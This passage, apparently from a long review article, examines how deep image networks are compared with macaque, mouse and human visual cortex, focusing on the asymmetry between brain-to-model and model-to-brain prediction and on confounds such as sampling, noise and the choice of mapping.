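1. They fitted a linear mapping from a brain area's responses to the activations of one layer, using seven-eighths of the images.
2. For the remaining images, they used the mapping to turn brain responses into activations and fed these into the layer.
3. The later layers processed the activations as usual and produced probabilities for each category.
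4. Sexton and Love compared these probabilities with the correct answer, or with what the network produced when it received the image itself.

Sexton and Love did this for every combination of brain area and network layer, using three existing data sets. Two consisted of human fMRI scans, and the third had recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques that viewed 3,200 images. The objects in the macaque images did not fit the network's categories well, so for these images they measured how much the network's output from brain input differed from its output from the image itself.

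The network could identify objects from brain activity well above chance. Standard classifiers trained directly on the fMRI data stayed at chance, probably because there were very few examples of each category. The network had already learned from about a million photographs and needed only a mapping from the brain data. The mapping even worked for categories left out when it was fitted, such as horses.

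Surprisingly, every brain area, including V1, drove the network most successfully through its later layers. When Sexton and Love applied the usual forward method to the same macaque recordings, they found the familiar match between earlier areas and earlier layers. They concluded that even early areas carry information about object category, although it makes up a small part of their activity.

They suggested that this information reaches early areas through feedback from IT. The timing of activity in the macaque recordings fitted this idea. Overall activity in V4 first helped predict later activity in IT, as expected if signals move forwards. But the part of the activity that could drive the network's answer appeared in IT before V4.

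Sexton and Love tested whether early layers are at a disadvantage because small errors there grow as they pass through the rest of the network. When they added noise to different layers, later layers removed much of it instead of amplifying it. When they replaced the brain data with a compressed version of the images' pixels, the earliest layers worked best. The method is therefore not inherently biased against early layers, but brain data could still be too noisy or sparse to reconstruct the activity of a large early layer. Sexton and Love accept this and reply that a claim of correspondence needs data good enough to support it.

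Sexton and Love's test and reverse predictivity use the same kind of mapping but can produce different results for the same layer. Their test scores the network's final answer, so an error in a unit matters only if later layers use that unit. If later layers ignored unit 4 in the example, brain activity could drive the network perfectly even though that unit's reverse score is 0%. Conversely, the neurons might predict most units well but miss the few the network needs to tell a dog from a bear, so the layer could have a high reverse score while the network answers incorrectly.

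This difference in scoring probably also explains the unusual match with late layers better than the direction of prediction does. Nonaka and colleagues also predicted AlexNet's units from brain activity, but they scored the units themselves, and early visual areas still matched early layers.

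## The asymmetry and the comparison between monkeys

Muzellec and Kar's central result is that prediction works much better from network to monkey than from monkey to network. According to their preprint's abstract, good models explain about 50% of the variance in IT responses, yet they often contain units that the recorded neurons cannot predict. Muzellec and Kar attribute these units to "biologically inaccessible dimensions", meaning that the networks represent something about the images that IT does not.

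Muzellec and Kar found the same pattern in AlexNet, Inception-v3, ResNet50v2 and a Vision Transformer, so the asymmetry is not specific to one design. It could still come from something the four share, such as their training data, since developers usually train all of them on the same large collection of labelled photographs.

### The size of the gap

Neither the team's abstracts nor the press release gives an average reverse score. Other work provides two figures, both based on an older set of recordings from 168 IT sites. The first is 0.10, from the AlexNet test run that Muzellec posted as S4b1n3. It is unclear from the note whether this is explained variance or an unsquared correlation. If it is a correlation, the explained variance is only about 1%.

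The second comes from Kostousov and colleagues, who measured an average reverse score of 12% for a version of ResNet-50. They had trained it without category labels, teaching it to recognise when two altered images came from the same photograph. They chose this kind of network because Muzellec and Kar had found an especially large asymmetry in it, so 12% may be lower than typical. The network's combined index was about 20%, which implies a forward score of roughly 60%, but this estimate is very loose because the published figures are rounded.

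Both figures come from recordings not used in the York study, and the second also comes from a different research group. The asymmetry is therefore not limited to the York team's data.

### What the second monkey adds

A low reverse score could simply mean that a few hundred noisy recording sites cannot predict anything well. As a control, Muzellec and Kar used each monkey's sites to predict the other's, and the scores were similar in both directions. They conclude in the preprint's abstract that the asymmetry between monkeys and models "reflects genuine representational mismatch".

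Symmetry alone does not establish this, because incomplete sampling could produce the same pattern. Suppose a network is a perfect copy of the brain. Both have four elements, which carry the independent features a, b, c and d. The electrodes reach only two neurons in each monkey: a and b in the first, b and c in the second. Ignoring noise, the scores would be:

- **Network to monkey:** 100% for either animal, because the network contains every recorded feature.
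- **Monkey to network:** 50%, because each monkey's two neurons predict two of the four units.
- **Monkey to monkey:** 50% in both directions, because the animals' samples share only b.

Prediction works equally well in both directions between the two monkeys, because their data have the same limitations. It is asymmetric between a monkey and the network, even though the network has no mismatch with the monkeys, because only the monkey's data are incomplete and noisy.

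A better test compares how well a monkey's neurons predict the network with how well they predict the other monkey's neurons. In the example, the two scores are equal for each monkey. They should also be equal on average for any perfect copy of a brain if the recorded neurons are random samples, because the same neurons do the predicting in both cases. A real mismatch would make the reverse score much lower than the monkey-to-monkey score.

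The abstracts do not give the monkey-to-monkey score either, but Kar and DiCarlo (2025) measured it in a separate experiment, reported in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*. They recorded IT responses to 640 images in eight macaques. Linear regression from one animal's IT to another's explained about 60% of the variance, after they extrapolated to correct for the limited number of neurons.

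| Predictors | Targets | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of good models | IT sites | About 50% | Muzellec and Kar |
| IT sites | Units of AlexNet | 0.10, where 1 is the ceiling | S4b1n3 |
| IT sites | Units of a ResNet-50 trained without labels | 12% | Kostousov and colleagues |
| IT sites | Another monkey's IT sites | About 60% | Kar and DiCarlo |

The last figure includes a correction for sampling that the reverse scores lack, so the table exaggerates the gap. Kar and DiCarlo's abstract doesn't give the uncorrected score, so the size of the exaggeration is unclear.

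A model as similar to a monkey as another monkey is would get a reverse score of about 60%, not 100%. A linear prediction from one animal's IT misses about 40% of the variance in another's, and that variance is plainly biological. A model unit that neurons predict poorly could therefore still resemble something in the brain.

The York team's control used only one pair of animals, so it can't show how much the symmetry would vary between pairs. Kar and DiCarlo's eight monkeys make 28 pairs, but their abstract doesn't report whether the two directions matched within each pair.

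### A few hundred sites and thousands of units

The most serious objection concerns sampling. If the thousands of units carry many more independent features than the 288 recorded sites do, predicting the units from the sites will lower the average. The number of units does not lower it by itself, because each unit gets its own regression. For example, a single neuron that carries feature a can predict ten thousand units that also carry a.

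Earlier work shows that small samples can make two systems look much less alike than they are. *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization* (2019) compared layers of the network VGG16 with random samples of its own units. The similarity scores were far too low for small samples and came close to their full values only with about 2,000 units.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found the same problem in monkeys. They divided the electrodes in one area of one animal's brain into two groups and compared the groups using CKA, the symmetric similarity score. The result should have been close to 1, but the standard methods gave much lower values. Their approximate formula for the measured share of the true score is:

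measured CKA / true CKA ≈ 1 / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) × (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)]

Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of neurons sampled from each system, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the systems' effective dimensionalities, roughly the number of independent directions along which their responses vary. If γ₁ and γ₂ are both 50 and the experimenters record 100 sites in each of two monkeys, the measured CKA is about 67% of the true value. If they instead compare one of the monkeys with a fully observed network of the same dimensionality, the measured CKA is about 82% of the true value.

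With a corrected method, Chun and colleagues estimated a CKA of about 0.3 between two monkeys' IT, compared with 0.6 for V1. Two networks also resembled IT less than they resembled V1, by a similar factor. Relative to the similarity between monkeys, the networks therefore matched IT about as well as V1. The uncorrected scores could not reliably show this. The finding doesn't contradict the reverse result, because CKA gives little weight to units that vary weakly, but it shows that sampling can change how a model appears to compare with a second monkey.

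These results concern similarity scores, but reverse predictivity uses regression. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write that their analysis extends to regression. They found that a small sample of neurons preserves the directions along which a population's activity varies most, but distorts the weaker ones. In a simulation with 30 sampled neurons and 200 images, this reversed the ranking of two models. The model that matched the brain better overall did so along weaker directions, so it appeared to match worse.

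Predicting one monkey's neurons from another's is a limited control because most of the variance in the target neurons lies along IT's strongest directions, which even a small sample captures. A network's units may vary mostly along directions that are present but weak in IT. The same recording sites could then predict another monkey's neurons well and the network's units badly, even though IT contains the information needed to predict them.

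Sampling does not seem to be the whole explanation. When Kostousov and colleagues retrained their network, its reverse score rose to 29% on the same recordings, so the 168 sites can support a score well above the original network's. But the retrained network also varied along fewer directions, which makes it easier to predict from a small sample.

The other finding comes from Thobani and colleagues' *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, which used human brain scans. Several networks had similar forward scores but clearly different reverse scores. If the reverse score reflected only the limitations of the brain data, the networks' reverse scores should have been about the same. The researchers still name the subsampling of neurons as a possible limitation of the brain-to-model direction, and plan to investigate it.

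A more direct test would be to use 288 units from a network's layer to predict the rest of that layer, with noise added to match the neurons. If those units predicted it far better than the neurons do, the small sample could not be the main cause of the low score. The York team's software can run this comparison, but the abstracts do not report doing so.

### A gap shared by both monkeys

The earlier example with features a, b and c shows how the control could miss a sampling problem. Two recorded neurons carried a and b, and the network's unit 4 carried c. Suppose IT also contains neurons that carry c, but the electrodes in both monkeys record only neurons that carry a and b. Each monkey's neurons then predict the other's with a score of 100%. Unit 4 still scores 0%, so the brain appears to lack c.

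How likely this is depends on how many IT neurons carry c. If a share f of them do and the electrodes sample neurons at random, the chance that n sites all miss the feature is (1 − f)ⁿ. The table assumes that the 288 sites are divided equally between the two animals:

| Share of IT neurons that carry c | Chance that one monkey's 144 sites miss it | Chance that both monkeys' sites miss it |
|---|---|---|
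| 5% | 0.06% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 1% | 24% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 87% | 75% |

Random sampling would therefore almost never miss a common feature in both animals. A feature carried by one neuron in a hundred would often be missing from one monkey's sample, but the monkeys would then predict each other less well, and the control would reveal the problem. Only rare features are likely to be missing from both samples. Random samples of this size would miss about three quarters of the features carried by one neuron in a thousand, and a network could have many units that each depend on a different rare feature.

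Researchers can test for this by repeating the analysis with fewer sites. If most units depended on features that rare, doubling the sample from 144 to 288 sites would raise the share of features it contains from 13% to 25%, and the reverse score would climb steeply. If the score instead levelled off well before 288 sites, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. Muzellec and Kar's software can produce the scores needed for this test, but their abstracts do not describe one.

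Even a flat curve would not rule out a gap, because in practice the samples aren't random. The electrode grids that Kar's team described in 2019 are less than 4 millimetres across, and neighbouring neurons in IT tend to prefer similar features. Surgeons are also likely to choose similar, accessible parts of IT in each animal. If the neurons that carry c cluster elsewhere, both monkeys' samples will miss them however many electrodes the grids have.

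Selecting recording sites can also leave the same gap in both monkeys' data. In 2019, Kar's team kept fewer than half of their electrodes, favouring those that responded clearly and distinguished well between the images. This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it may discard neurons that respond to few of the images. Applying the same rule to both monkeys would remove the same kinds of neurons from each.

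Recordings from more of IT would address both problems. Chun and colleagues used a newer data set with 1,046 electrodes in one monkey and 960 in another, although these were spread across V1, V4 and IT.

### Noise in the predicting neurons

Noise in the neurons lowers the reverse score, but the comparison between monkeys uses the same noisy neurons to predict another monkey's neurons. If they were too noisy to be useful, those predictions would be poor too. Kar and DiCarlo's figure of about 60%, although corrected for sampling, suggests that IT recordings predict much better than that. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain very low reverse scores.

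It does not rule out a problem with weak signals. Suppose c accounts for a share s of the variance at every site, and noise that is independent between sites accounts for a share e. If the regression could remove all the other signals perfectly, n sites would explain this much of unit 4:

explained share = ns / (ns + e)

With 288 sites and a noise share of 20%, the neurons could explain 94% of the unit's variance if c made up 1% of each site's variance. They could explain 59% if c made up 0.1%, and 13% if it made up 0.01%. These are best cases, because a real regression has to estimate its weights from a limited number of images, and nearby sites share some noise that averaging does not remove. Ridge regression also shrinks the weights, which makes weak signals harder to recover.

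Noise could therefore hide a feature that is very weak throughout IT, so a low reverse score can't distinguish such a feature from one that IT lacks. If the feature were present but weak, "biologically inaccessible" would be too strong, though the network would still differ from IT by giving the feature far more weight.

Noise in the predictors is harder to correct for than noise in the targets. Thobani and colleagues, who used human brain scans with only three showings of each image, corrected only for noise in the targets and call correcting for noise in the predictors a "major open challenge". The problem is smaller in the older macaque recordings, where Kostousov and colleagues averaged the responses to 50 showings of each image and kept only sites with a reliability above 0.7.

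### The choice of images

Both comparisons use the same images, so the control shows that the set is large and varied enough for one monkey's neurons to predict another's, but not that it is suitable for testing every unit in a network. The main set has only ten kinds of object, whereas networks often learn to recognise a thousand. A unit that helps a network tell types of boat apart may respond only weakly to bears, chairs and faces. Reverse predictivity would still count these weak responses as much as another unit's strong ones.

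Units that rarely respond are also hard to predict. If a unit responds to only five of 1,320 images, the regression has almost no data from which to learn the right weights. The neurons may encode the relevant feature and still fail to predict the unit on new images. Neurons that respond this rarely would probably not pass a selection for clear, reliable responses, so the monkey-to-monkey comparison would include fewer such targets.

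A narrow image set can also make the reverse score too high, because features that vary independently in the world may be correlated in a small set of pictures. If roundness (a) and fine texture (c) had a correlation of 0.7 across the images, a neuron that carried only a would explain 49% of the variance in unit 4. With more varied pictures, the correlation might disappear, and the unit's score would then fall to 0%. It is therefore unclear whether a broader set would narrow the gap or widen it.

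The older recordings are a partial check, since they used different images and still produced low reverse scores. But those images also showed a small number of object types against backgrounds. The newer data set that Chun and colleagues used would be a better test because it has 20,000 natural images from 1,854 object categories. The York team's 300 additional images vary in style but show the same ten objects.

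The monkeys' activity during viewing seems to matter less. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, a later study from Kar's laboratory, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) recorded from 155 and 109 reliable sites in two macaques, using the same 1,320 images. The monkeys either viewed the images passively or performed the object discrimination task. Across 38 networks, forward scores were significantly higher during passive viewing. The reported test found no significant difference in reverse scores (p = 0.577), although the abstract describes them as higher too. The task had a larger effect on both scores late in the response, between 170 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared.

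## How the choice of mapping affects the result

A unit that scores 0% in Muzellec and Kar's test might still depend on the neurons in a way that no weighted sum can capture. "Unpredictable" therefore means unpredictable by a particular class of functions, and another class can give a different score for the same data.

In the earlier noise-free example, one neuron carries feature a and the other carries b. The table adds a unit that carries the product a × b, and assumes that both features vary symmetrically around zero:

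| The unit carries | Best single neuron | Best weighted sum | Best function of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| a + b | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| a × b | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| c | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neurons lack only c. A linear test also gives a × b a score of 0%, even though the two neurons determine it completely. This score can still count against the model, because the network has already computed the product, while a brain with only these two neurons would need a further step. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) explains that many researchers favour linear mappings because a weighted sum approximates what the next brain area could read out.

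### From single-unit matching to deep networks

The strictest mapping pairs each unit with a single partner. *Convergent Learning* (2015) tried this on separately trained copies of the same network by reordering one copy's units to match the other's. This requires equal numbers on both sides, so it can't be used to compare a few hundred recording sites with thousands of units.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this restriction. They compare the problem to shipping goods between warehouses. With N neurons and M units, each neuron holds 1/N of the goods and each unit needs 1/M. The best plan ships as much as possible between strongly correlated pairs:

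score = largest possible sum of Pᵢⱼ × rᵢⱼ

Here rᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i and unit j, and Pᵢⱼ is the amount shipped between them. With the original four units (a, b, a + b and c), each neuron ships a quarter of the goods to its exact match. One neuron ships another quarter to a + b, at a correlation of 0.71. The last quarter has to go to c, at a correlation of 0, because every unit must receive its share. This lowers the score to 0.68 in either direction.

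Without that rule, even single-unit matching favours large layers. Khosla and Williams describe two uncorrelated networks, X and Y, and a larger network, Z, that contains the units of both. If each unit in X or Y is simply matched to its best partner in Z, both networks match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5 with Z. The blind spot of forward predictivity therefore comes from its direction, so a stricter class of functions does not remove it.

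The main argument for strict matching is that the responses of individual units are not arbitrary. Khosla and Williams took networks trained from different random starting weights and gradually replaced one network's units with mixtures of those units. The soft-matching score fell steadily, but an ordinary regression could predict just as well from the mixtures as from the original units. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that single-unit response patterns are also consistent between individuals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. A linear mapping does not measure this similarity.

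Strict matching, however, can miss features that two systems share but mix differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) examines this problem. Suppose two units in one network carry uncorrelated signals a and b with equal variance, and two units in another carry a + b and a − b. Each network contains all the information in the other, but no unit in one correlates above 0.71 with a unit in the other. Recording sites that blend signals from several neurons add to the problem.

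At the other extreme, a researcher could train a deep network to do the mapping. Ivanova and colleagues warn that a powerful mapping can turn the features of an early layer into those of a late one, erasing the difference the researcher wanted to measure. A flexible enough mapping would make the reverse test meaningless. An image network is itself a function from pixels to units, so the mapping could predict every unit from any neurons that preserve the details of the image, including those in the retina. Fitting such a mapping would also take far more images than most experiments provide.

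Linear regression lies between these extremes, but it may still be too flexible to identify the right model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then simulated answers from one fitted network and refitted all 20 to those answers. The network that had produced the answers fitted them best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated trials. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time, so the method does help identify the right model, but the best-fitting model is often the wrong one.

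Avitan and Golan studied behaviour, but Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, found a similar problem using brain scans. They used 47 networks to predict the brain activity of ten people watching short videos. In most visual areas, several very different networks effectively tied for first place, and the best ones predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

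### The inter-animal transform class

Thobani and colleagues propose choosing which functions to allow by comparing animals with each other. Their inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of functions that still accurately maps one animal's responses onto another's in the same brain area. If a stricter class fails between two animals, its failure on a model is not evidence against that model. A looser class could hide real differences.

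Nobody can check every possible class of functions, so Thobani and colleagues compared a handful on two measures. Predictivity is how accurately a class maps a brain area in one subject to the same area in another. Specificity is how well the class separates areas, so that V1 in one subject looks more like V1 in another than like V4.

Thobani and colleagues point out that a very strict class of mappings can fail to match an area in one subject to the same area in another, which specificity also requires. Researchers had often assumed that stricter classes predict less well but are more specific.

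The approach requires mapping in both directions because the relation between two animals has no preferred direction. A model that could pass for a typical animal must satisfy two conditions, with f and g from the same class:

f(model) ≈ animal and g(animal) ≈ model

The usual forward test checks only how well a model's units predict neural responses. The NeuroAI Turing Test of Feather and colleagues compares animals with each other to set the score a model must reach. Thobani and colleagues also use these comparisons to choose how to calculate the score.

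### The effect of the activation function

A unit's activation function is the non-linear function it applies to the sum of its weighted inputs. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Similarly, neurons cannot fire fewer than zero spikes.

To see how this affects the mapping, Thobani and colleagues trained networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images. The networks were therefore about as similar as separately trained networks can be. Even so, when linear regression was used to predict a layer in one network from the same layer in another, the predictions were close before the activation function but only moderately accurate after it. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) reproduce this result as a sawtooth pattern, in which the networks become less similar at each activation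 function and more similar again at the next weighted sum.

A simplified case shows how large the loss can be. Suppose 100 units in network A have independent totals that follow a bell curve across images, and each responds when its total is above zero. A unit in network B receives the sum of those 100 totals. Before the activation functions, A predicts B's unit perfectly. Afterwards, the best possible weighted sum depends on how high B's unit sets its threshold:

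| Share of images that activate B's unit | Explained variance before activation | Explained variance after activation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 57% |
| 16% | 100% | 30% |
| 2% | 100% | 8% |

Thobani and colleagues' correction reverses the activation function before fitting the weights. It can't undo ReLU exactly, because every negative total becomes the same zero. They therefore trained versions of their networks with softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is a smooth curve that never quite reaches zero, and added noise like that of spiking neurons. Softplus is also more realistic, because a neuron's input fluctuates and can trigger a spike even when its average is below the threshold. The correction has three steps:

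1. Recover each predicting unit's total x from its average activation y, using x = ln(eʸ − 1).
2. Fit a weighted sum of these totals.
3. Apply softplus to the result to predict the target unit's activation.

Because the exact activation function of real neurons is unknown, Thobani and colleagues approximate the first step with a power transformation that brings the distribution of each neuron's responses closer to a bell curve. The idea goes back to an earlier conference abstract by some of the same researchers, *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison* (Sagastuy Brena, Nayebi and colleagues, 2023). It found that a mapping with a neuron-like non-linearity predicted one animal's neural responses from another's substantially better than linear regression did.

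In the simulation, two networks with the same mechanism scored well below 100%, so a low linear reverse score is not enough to show that a network and a brain work differently. The monkey-to-monkey comparison allows for some of this shortfall, because both monkeys' neurons have thresholds.

The network's units plausibly respond to far fewer images than the recording sites do, since a site often pools several neurons and researchers tend to keep the sites that respond clearly. This could reduce accuracy less in the forward direction, from network to IT, because the regression can combine thousands of rarely active units. An asymmetry could then appear even if IT contained all the information in the network.

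One result counts against this explanation. Kostousov and colleagues measured their reverse score of 12% in a batch-normalisation layer, which rescales the totals before the activation function is applied, so the thresholds of those units cannot have lowered the score. The neurons' thresholds could still have lowered it, but they would also make it harder to predict one monkey's neurons from another's, and Kar and DiCarlo reported about 60% for that prediction.

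Muzellec and Kar don't state in their abstracts whether they scored units before or after the activation function. Their software offers only linear methods, so repeating the monkey-to-monkey and monkey-to-model comparisons with a correction would be a useful check. If the gap between them shrank, part of the apparent mismatch would come from the linear mapping.

### Do hard tasks make the choice unimportant?

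Yamins and Nayebi, who also worked on the inter-animal study, argue that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot". They prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that match linearly must also match unit by unit.

The proof relies on the activation function. With ReLU, a unit's response has a sharp bend at its threshold, and a linear mapping can't remove that bend. Suppose two networks match linearly both before an activation function and at the next layer. Their bends must occur in the same places, so each unit that matters for the task has a counterpart in the other network, up to a change of scale. A second theorem covers networks with no redundant units. If two such networks match linearly at a late layer, their earlier layers match too, with rare exceptions.

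The first theorem guarantees that the share of matched units is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of non-linear units that can solve the task. If a task needs 600 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 60% of them must match. Harder tasks need more units, so their solutions can differ less.

The guarantee weakens as the linear match gets worse, so it has little bearing on current networks and IT. If the match were exact, each system's activity could be recovered from the other's, and the reverse score would be 100% in the absence of noise and sampling limits. The measured scores are far lower. Yamins and Nayebi also leave open whether real brains and trained networks are free of redundant units, as the second theorem requires.

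In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams, who developed soft matching with Khosla, instead recommends reporting several measures because they capture different things. A high regression score shows that one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high score on a geometric measure such as CKA shows that both organise information in the same way. This seems the safer advice because today's networks match the brain imperfectly.

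### Results in mice

Thobani and colleagues also tested their candidate classes on electrode recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice. The mice saw 118 visual stimuli, and the researchers averaged the responses over 50 showings of each. They used the pooled responses of neurons from some mice to predict the responses of neurons in a mouse they had left out.

Soft matching predicted the left-out mouse worst. Linear regression did much better, and the approximate correction for the activation function did better still. Soft matching was also worse than ridge regression at telling brain areas apart. The ranking was largely the same as in the simulated networks. Having only 118 stimuli for fitting a mapping lowered all the scores.

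The researchers then compared the mouse data with five layers from each of four networks and measured how far apart the networks' scores were. Stricter mappings separated the networks more when the networks were used to predict the mouse data, while looser mappings separated them more in the reverse direction. Averaged over both directions, the mappings separated the networks about equally well. Testing only the forward direction would have made linear regression look poor at telling the networks apart.

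### Human brain scans and topographic networks

For people, Thobani and colleagues used fMRI responses to 1,000 images in seven visual areas. Ridge regression predicted one person's brain responses from another's most accurately, and it also separated the areas best. Sparse regressions, such as lasso, did worse at both. Correcting for the activation function brought no clear improvement, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show the effect.

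They then turned to a dispute about topographic networks, which imitate the way similar neurons cluster in the visual cortex, as face-responsive neurons do in IT. A topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN) gives each unit a position on a simulated sheet of cortex. During training, it minimises a combined error:

total error = task error + α × spatial error

The spatial error is high when neighbouring units respond differently, and α sets its weight. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) reported that TDANNs develop face clusters similar to those in IT.

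Earlier researchers had asked whether the units of topographic networks respond more like the brain than those of ordinary networks. Linear regression from model to brain showed almost no difference between the two kinds of network. One-to-one matching favoured a topographic network with α = 0.25, but its scores were low for every network, which made the evidence hard to interpret.

Thobani and colleagues ran ridge regression in both directions. The networks' model-to-brain scores were again about the same, but their brain-to-model scores differed strongly, and much more than with soft matching. The networks with α = 0.25 and 0.5 scored as the most brain-like, which agrees with earlier evidence that networks with α = 0.25 best reproduced the layout of the visual cortex.

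A measure can show large differences between models and still rank them incorrectly. The spatial error makes neighbouring units respond alike, so a topographic layer may vary in fewer independent ways and be easier to predict from limited brain data. A stronger spatial error should make units even more alike, but the best scores came at intermediate values of α, which is some evidence that this similarity doesn't fully explain them.

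*Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* found that topographic networks reproduce the division between animate and inanimate objects in the ventral part of the human visual cortex. They did not reproduce the map in the lateral part, which is organized by the actions associated with objects.

A second comparison used four networks that Khosla and Williams had tested on the same collection of brain scans: AlexNet, ResNet50, a Vision Transformer and a hybrid of the last two. They had found that forward regression ranked all combinations of network and brain region similarly, while soft matching favoured AlexNet and ResNet50 over the transformers as models of the ventral stream. Regression in both directions separated the four networks more than soft matching did.

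Soft matching may also have been unfair to the transformers. According to Yamins and Nayebi, the main pathway carrying information between a transformer's layers has no preferred set of individual units, so a search for one-to-one matches there would miss similarities elsewhere in the network. Regression avoids this problem because it does not depend on matching single units.

Thobani and colleagues independently support the York approach. They started by asking which functions relate one animal's neural responses to another's, do not cite Muzellec and Kar, and tested mice and people instead of macaques. They still concluded that a fair comparison needs mapping in both directions, because predicting the model from the brain can reveal model features that have no counterpart in the brain.

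Their support for a purely linear test is weaker. Ridge regression was the best mapping class for human fMRI, but a non-linear correction did better in the mice, where electrodes recorded neurons directly, as in the York experiment.

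## The model units that neurons can and cannot predict

A network's average reverse score doesn't show how widely the scores of its individual units vary. Researchers can use the individual scores to sort the units from best to worst predicted. In their preprint's abstract, Muzellec and Kar call the well-predicted units "common", because the network shares them with IT, and the poorly predicted ones "unique".

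Muzellec and Kar's software sets no boundary between the groups, and researchers have used different cutoffs. In their 2025 conference abstract, Muzellec and Kar compared the top tenth of units with the bottom tenth, which they called "best" and "worst". Kostousov and colleagues used the top and bottom fifths. Under both rules, most units belong to neither group. The wider top group includes units with lower scores, so averages from the two papers are not directly comparable.

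Both rules also rank units only against others in the same model. Even a perfect copy of a monkey's brain would have a worst-predicted tenth, and the best-predicted tenth of a poor model's units might still score badly. The comparison between monkeys could supply a fixed threshold instead. For example, a unit might count as unique only if the neurons predict it worse than they predict 95% of the sites in another monkey.

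### The link to behaviour

Muzellec and Kar also tested whether a unit's rank is related to how well it predicts behaviour, using the choices that people and monkeys made in the object discrimination task. Across object categories, the highest-ranked units predicted both human and macaque performance more accurately than the lowest-ranked units did. Muzellec and Kar do not explain in the abstract how they turned activations into predicted performance. A common method is to train a simple classifier on one group of units, then check whether its accuracy drops on the same images as people's does.

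The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in a permutation test. In a typical permutation test, researchers shuffle the labels "best" and "worst" many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. The abstract gives no effect size, and the p-value would fit correlations with behaviour of 0.60 and 0.55 for the two groups as well as 0.60 and 0.20. The abstract also doesn't mention a comparison with a random tenth of the units, so the best units could be unusually good, the worst unusually bad, or both.

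Some link was to be expected, because object identity is easy to read from IT activity and units that IT neurons predict well are therefore likely to carry it too. The unique units could still have predicted behaviour just as well, but they did worse. This is modest evidence against the idea that the electrodes missed the matching neurons, since random gaps in the recordings should affect useful and useless features alike. The evidence is only modest because a small sample of neurons captures IT's strongest signals best, and those may also matter most for behaviour.

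Muzellec and Kar found a similar pattern among neurons. IT neurons that could be predicted well from other monkeys' IT neurons were also better at predicting human behaviour, which they suggest may reflect neural mechanisms common to both species. Noise could explain part of this, because a noisy recording site is both hard to predict and a poor guide to behaviour. But it can't explain the result for network units, whose activations have no noise. Some real neurons also have a weak link to behaviour, so a weak link does not show that a network unit has no counterpart in the brain.

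### What unique units might be

The network may need these units for its training task. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that each system represents whatever is useful under its own constraints. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot, and this is not a flaw in their vision. A network's constraints include its design, training images and objective. Most conventionally trained image networks rely more on texture than people do, so a unit tuned to fur could be important to a network but have no counterpart in IT.

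Unique units could also reflect variation in activity that neither helps nor hurts the model's performance. Training starts from random weights and changes them only to reduce errors, so such variation can remain.

Finally, the brain may hold the same information elsewhere or in another form. V4 might carry a texture signal that is lost in IT, or the signal might be in a part of IT that the electrodes did not reach. A unit could also depend on the recorded neurons in a way that no weighted sum captures, like the product a × b in the earlier example.

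These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | If researchers switch the units off | If they retrain from new random weights | If they use other brain areas or a non-linear mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training task needs them | The network makes more errors | Similar units return | Prediction stays poor |
| They are surplus variation | Little changes | Most do not return | Prediction stays poor |
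| The brain holds the feature elsewhere or in another form | Either result is possible | Either result is possible | Prediction improves |

The tests have weaknesses. Switching off a useful unit may not hurt the model's performance if other units duplicate it, and a mapping that is too flexible could predict almost anything. Muzellec and Kar do not report any of these tests on the unique units in their abstracts.

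Some unique units may be mixtures of several features. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compared four image networks and measured how closely each unit correlated with its best match in another network. In all twelve pairings, units that responded selectively to one clear concept tended to have closer matches. The evidence from macaque cortex was weaker. In one comparison between two animals, the correlation between selectivity and closeness of match was 0.16 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

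Mixing alone would not produce a low reverse score, however, because a regression can rebuild a sum such as a + b. The score would be low only if the recordings lacked a or b, or if the unit combined them non-linearly.

### Retraining the same network

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, provide evidence on the second test in the table. They did not score individual units. Instead, they split the activity of each layer into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation ordered by how much variance each accounts for. They gave each component two scores, using 872 photographs:

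- **Universality:** how well the activity of other networks predicts the component, taking the median correlation across those networks.
- **Brain similarity:** how well fMRI responses from the visual cortex predict it, averaged over eight people. This is reverse prediction with human brain scans.

In one experiment, Chen and Bonner compared 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Most of the 36,596 components scored near zero on both measures. Few of these low-scoring components can be essential to the task, because the other networks learned it from the same images without them. Chen and Bonner suggest that these components are either leftovers from the starting weights or strategies that only one network happened to learn.

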